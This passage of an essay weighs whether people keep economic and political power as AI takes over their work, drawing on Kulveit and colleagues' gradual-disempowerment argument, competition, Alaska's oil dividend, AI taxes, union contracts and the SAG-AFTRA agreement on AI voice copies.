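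Other cases suggest that the link between labour and power is weaker than the argument requires. Migrants make up more than nine in ten workers in Qatar, but the state gives far more generous benefits to its citizens. The American South depended on the labour of enslaved people, but that didn't free them. Most pensioners in rich democracies do no paid work, yet governments spend large sums on them.

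| | Strong political rights | Weak political rights |
|---|---|---|
| Economy depends on their labour | Most workers in rich democracies | Enslaved cotton workers, migrants in Qatar |
| Economy depends little on their labour | Pensioners in rich democracies | Many people in Equatorial Guinea |

The table suggests that political rights protect people at least as well as being needed does. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners are safe because they live among working people who expect to retire, and that nobody knows how long their rights would last if almost everyone were in the bottom row. That is a good reply, but it makes the danger depend on whether rights can survive, not on whether people have jobs.

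### Whether competition and small firms would spread the gains

One reason for optimism is that AI may not stay in a few hands. In another of their essays, Drago and Laine describe research on how metals affected power in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron allowed whole armies to carry good weapons, and power and wealth spread more widely. The gains from AI will spread further if AI becomes widely available, as iron did.

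Competition could help in the same way. Suppose the hospital pays an analyst $100 for a report that AI can produce for $5. If only one company sells the AI, it might charge $90 and keep most of the saving. If ten companies sell equally good AI, the price should fall close to $5, leaving the hospital nearly $95 to spend on patients. Competition moves gains from AI companies to their customers, but it doesn't give the analyst another income. It also makes it harder for employers to keep people they could replace, which is why Kulveit and colleagues count competition among the causes of disempowerment.

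The analyst could respond by starting a firm. AI agents can now write the software, prepare the accounts and answer customers' questions, so someone with a good idea may need no staff and very little money. Workers who could realistically start a firm would also have more bargaining power, because they could refuse a bad offer.

The evidence so far suggests that starting something has become easier but succeeding hasn't. The surge in new iPhone apps, for example, brought no increase in total ratings. If AI lets the analyst start a firm cheaply, it lets thousands of others do so too, and the advantage moves to people who already have customers, savings or a good reputation. The startups that found more uses for AI earned more but didn't hire more people.

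### Votes, taxes, unions and shared ownership

Other replies rely on rights that people have whether or not their labour is scarce. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and someone who owns a share of a fund gets the dividend without working.

Alaska has tested shared ownership since 1982 by paying almost every resident an equal annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend has lasted over 40 years, which shows voters can protect such a scheme. But in 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each person's payment from around $2,050 to $1,022. A dividend from AI would need stronger legal protection if people had to live on it.

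Taxing AI directly is another option, though a small tax wouldn't raise much. In May 2025, Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from using AI models could go to the government for redistribution. On revenue of $100 billion, this would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each American. A tax at that rate could replace wages only if AI companies' revenue became a large part of the economy.

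Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted, adaptive policies instead of sweeping intervention, because AI will affect workers differently. That seems sensible if AI mainly displaces particular groups, such as young office workers. But this approach would do little about the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They propose measuring human influence as well as employment, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

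Drago and Laine argue that better institutions won't be stable unless people also remain economically useful. They want developers to build AI that helps individuals and small groups compete with large organisations. The outcome would be similar to the original prediction, with people using AI to pursue problems they choose, but they think society has to build it because it won't happen by default.

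Workers have had mixed results in seeking a say over AI at work. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about their jobs, and would have barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. The governor vetoed it in October.

Unions did better where they could stop production. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts closed the ports for three days in October 2024. The following February, they ratified a contract that raised pay by 62% over six years and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. But they had this power because the ports still needed their labor, which supports the view that people should secure their rights before AI can do their work.

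Video game performers have tried to deal with that problem in advance. After a strike of almost a year, members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved an agreement in July 2025 that requires companies to get performers' consent before using AI copies of their voices or movements. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so a company can't use the copies to make new material while they refuse to work. This preserves some of their bargaining power even when AI can imitate them. But the agreement binds only the companies that signed it, and a studio might avoid its requirements by using a synthetic voice that doesn't resemble anyone.
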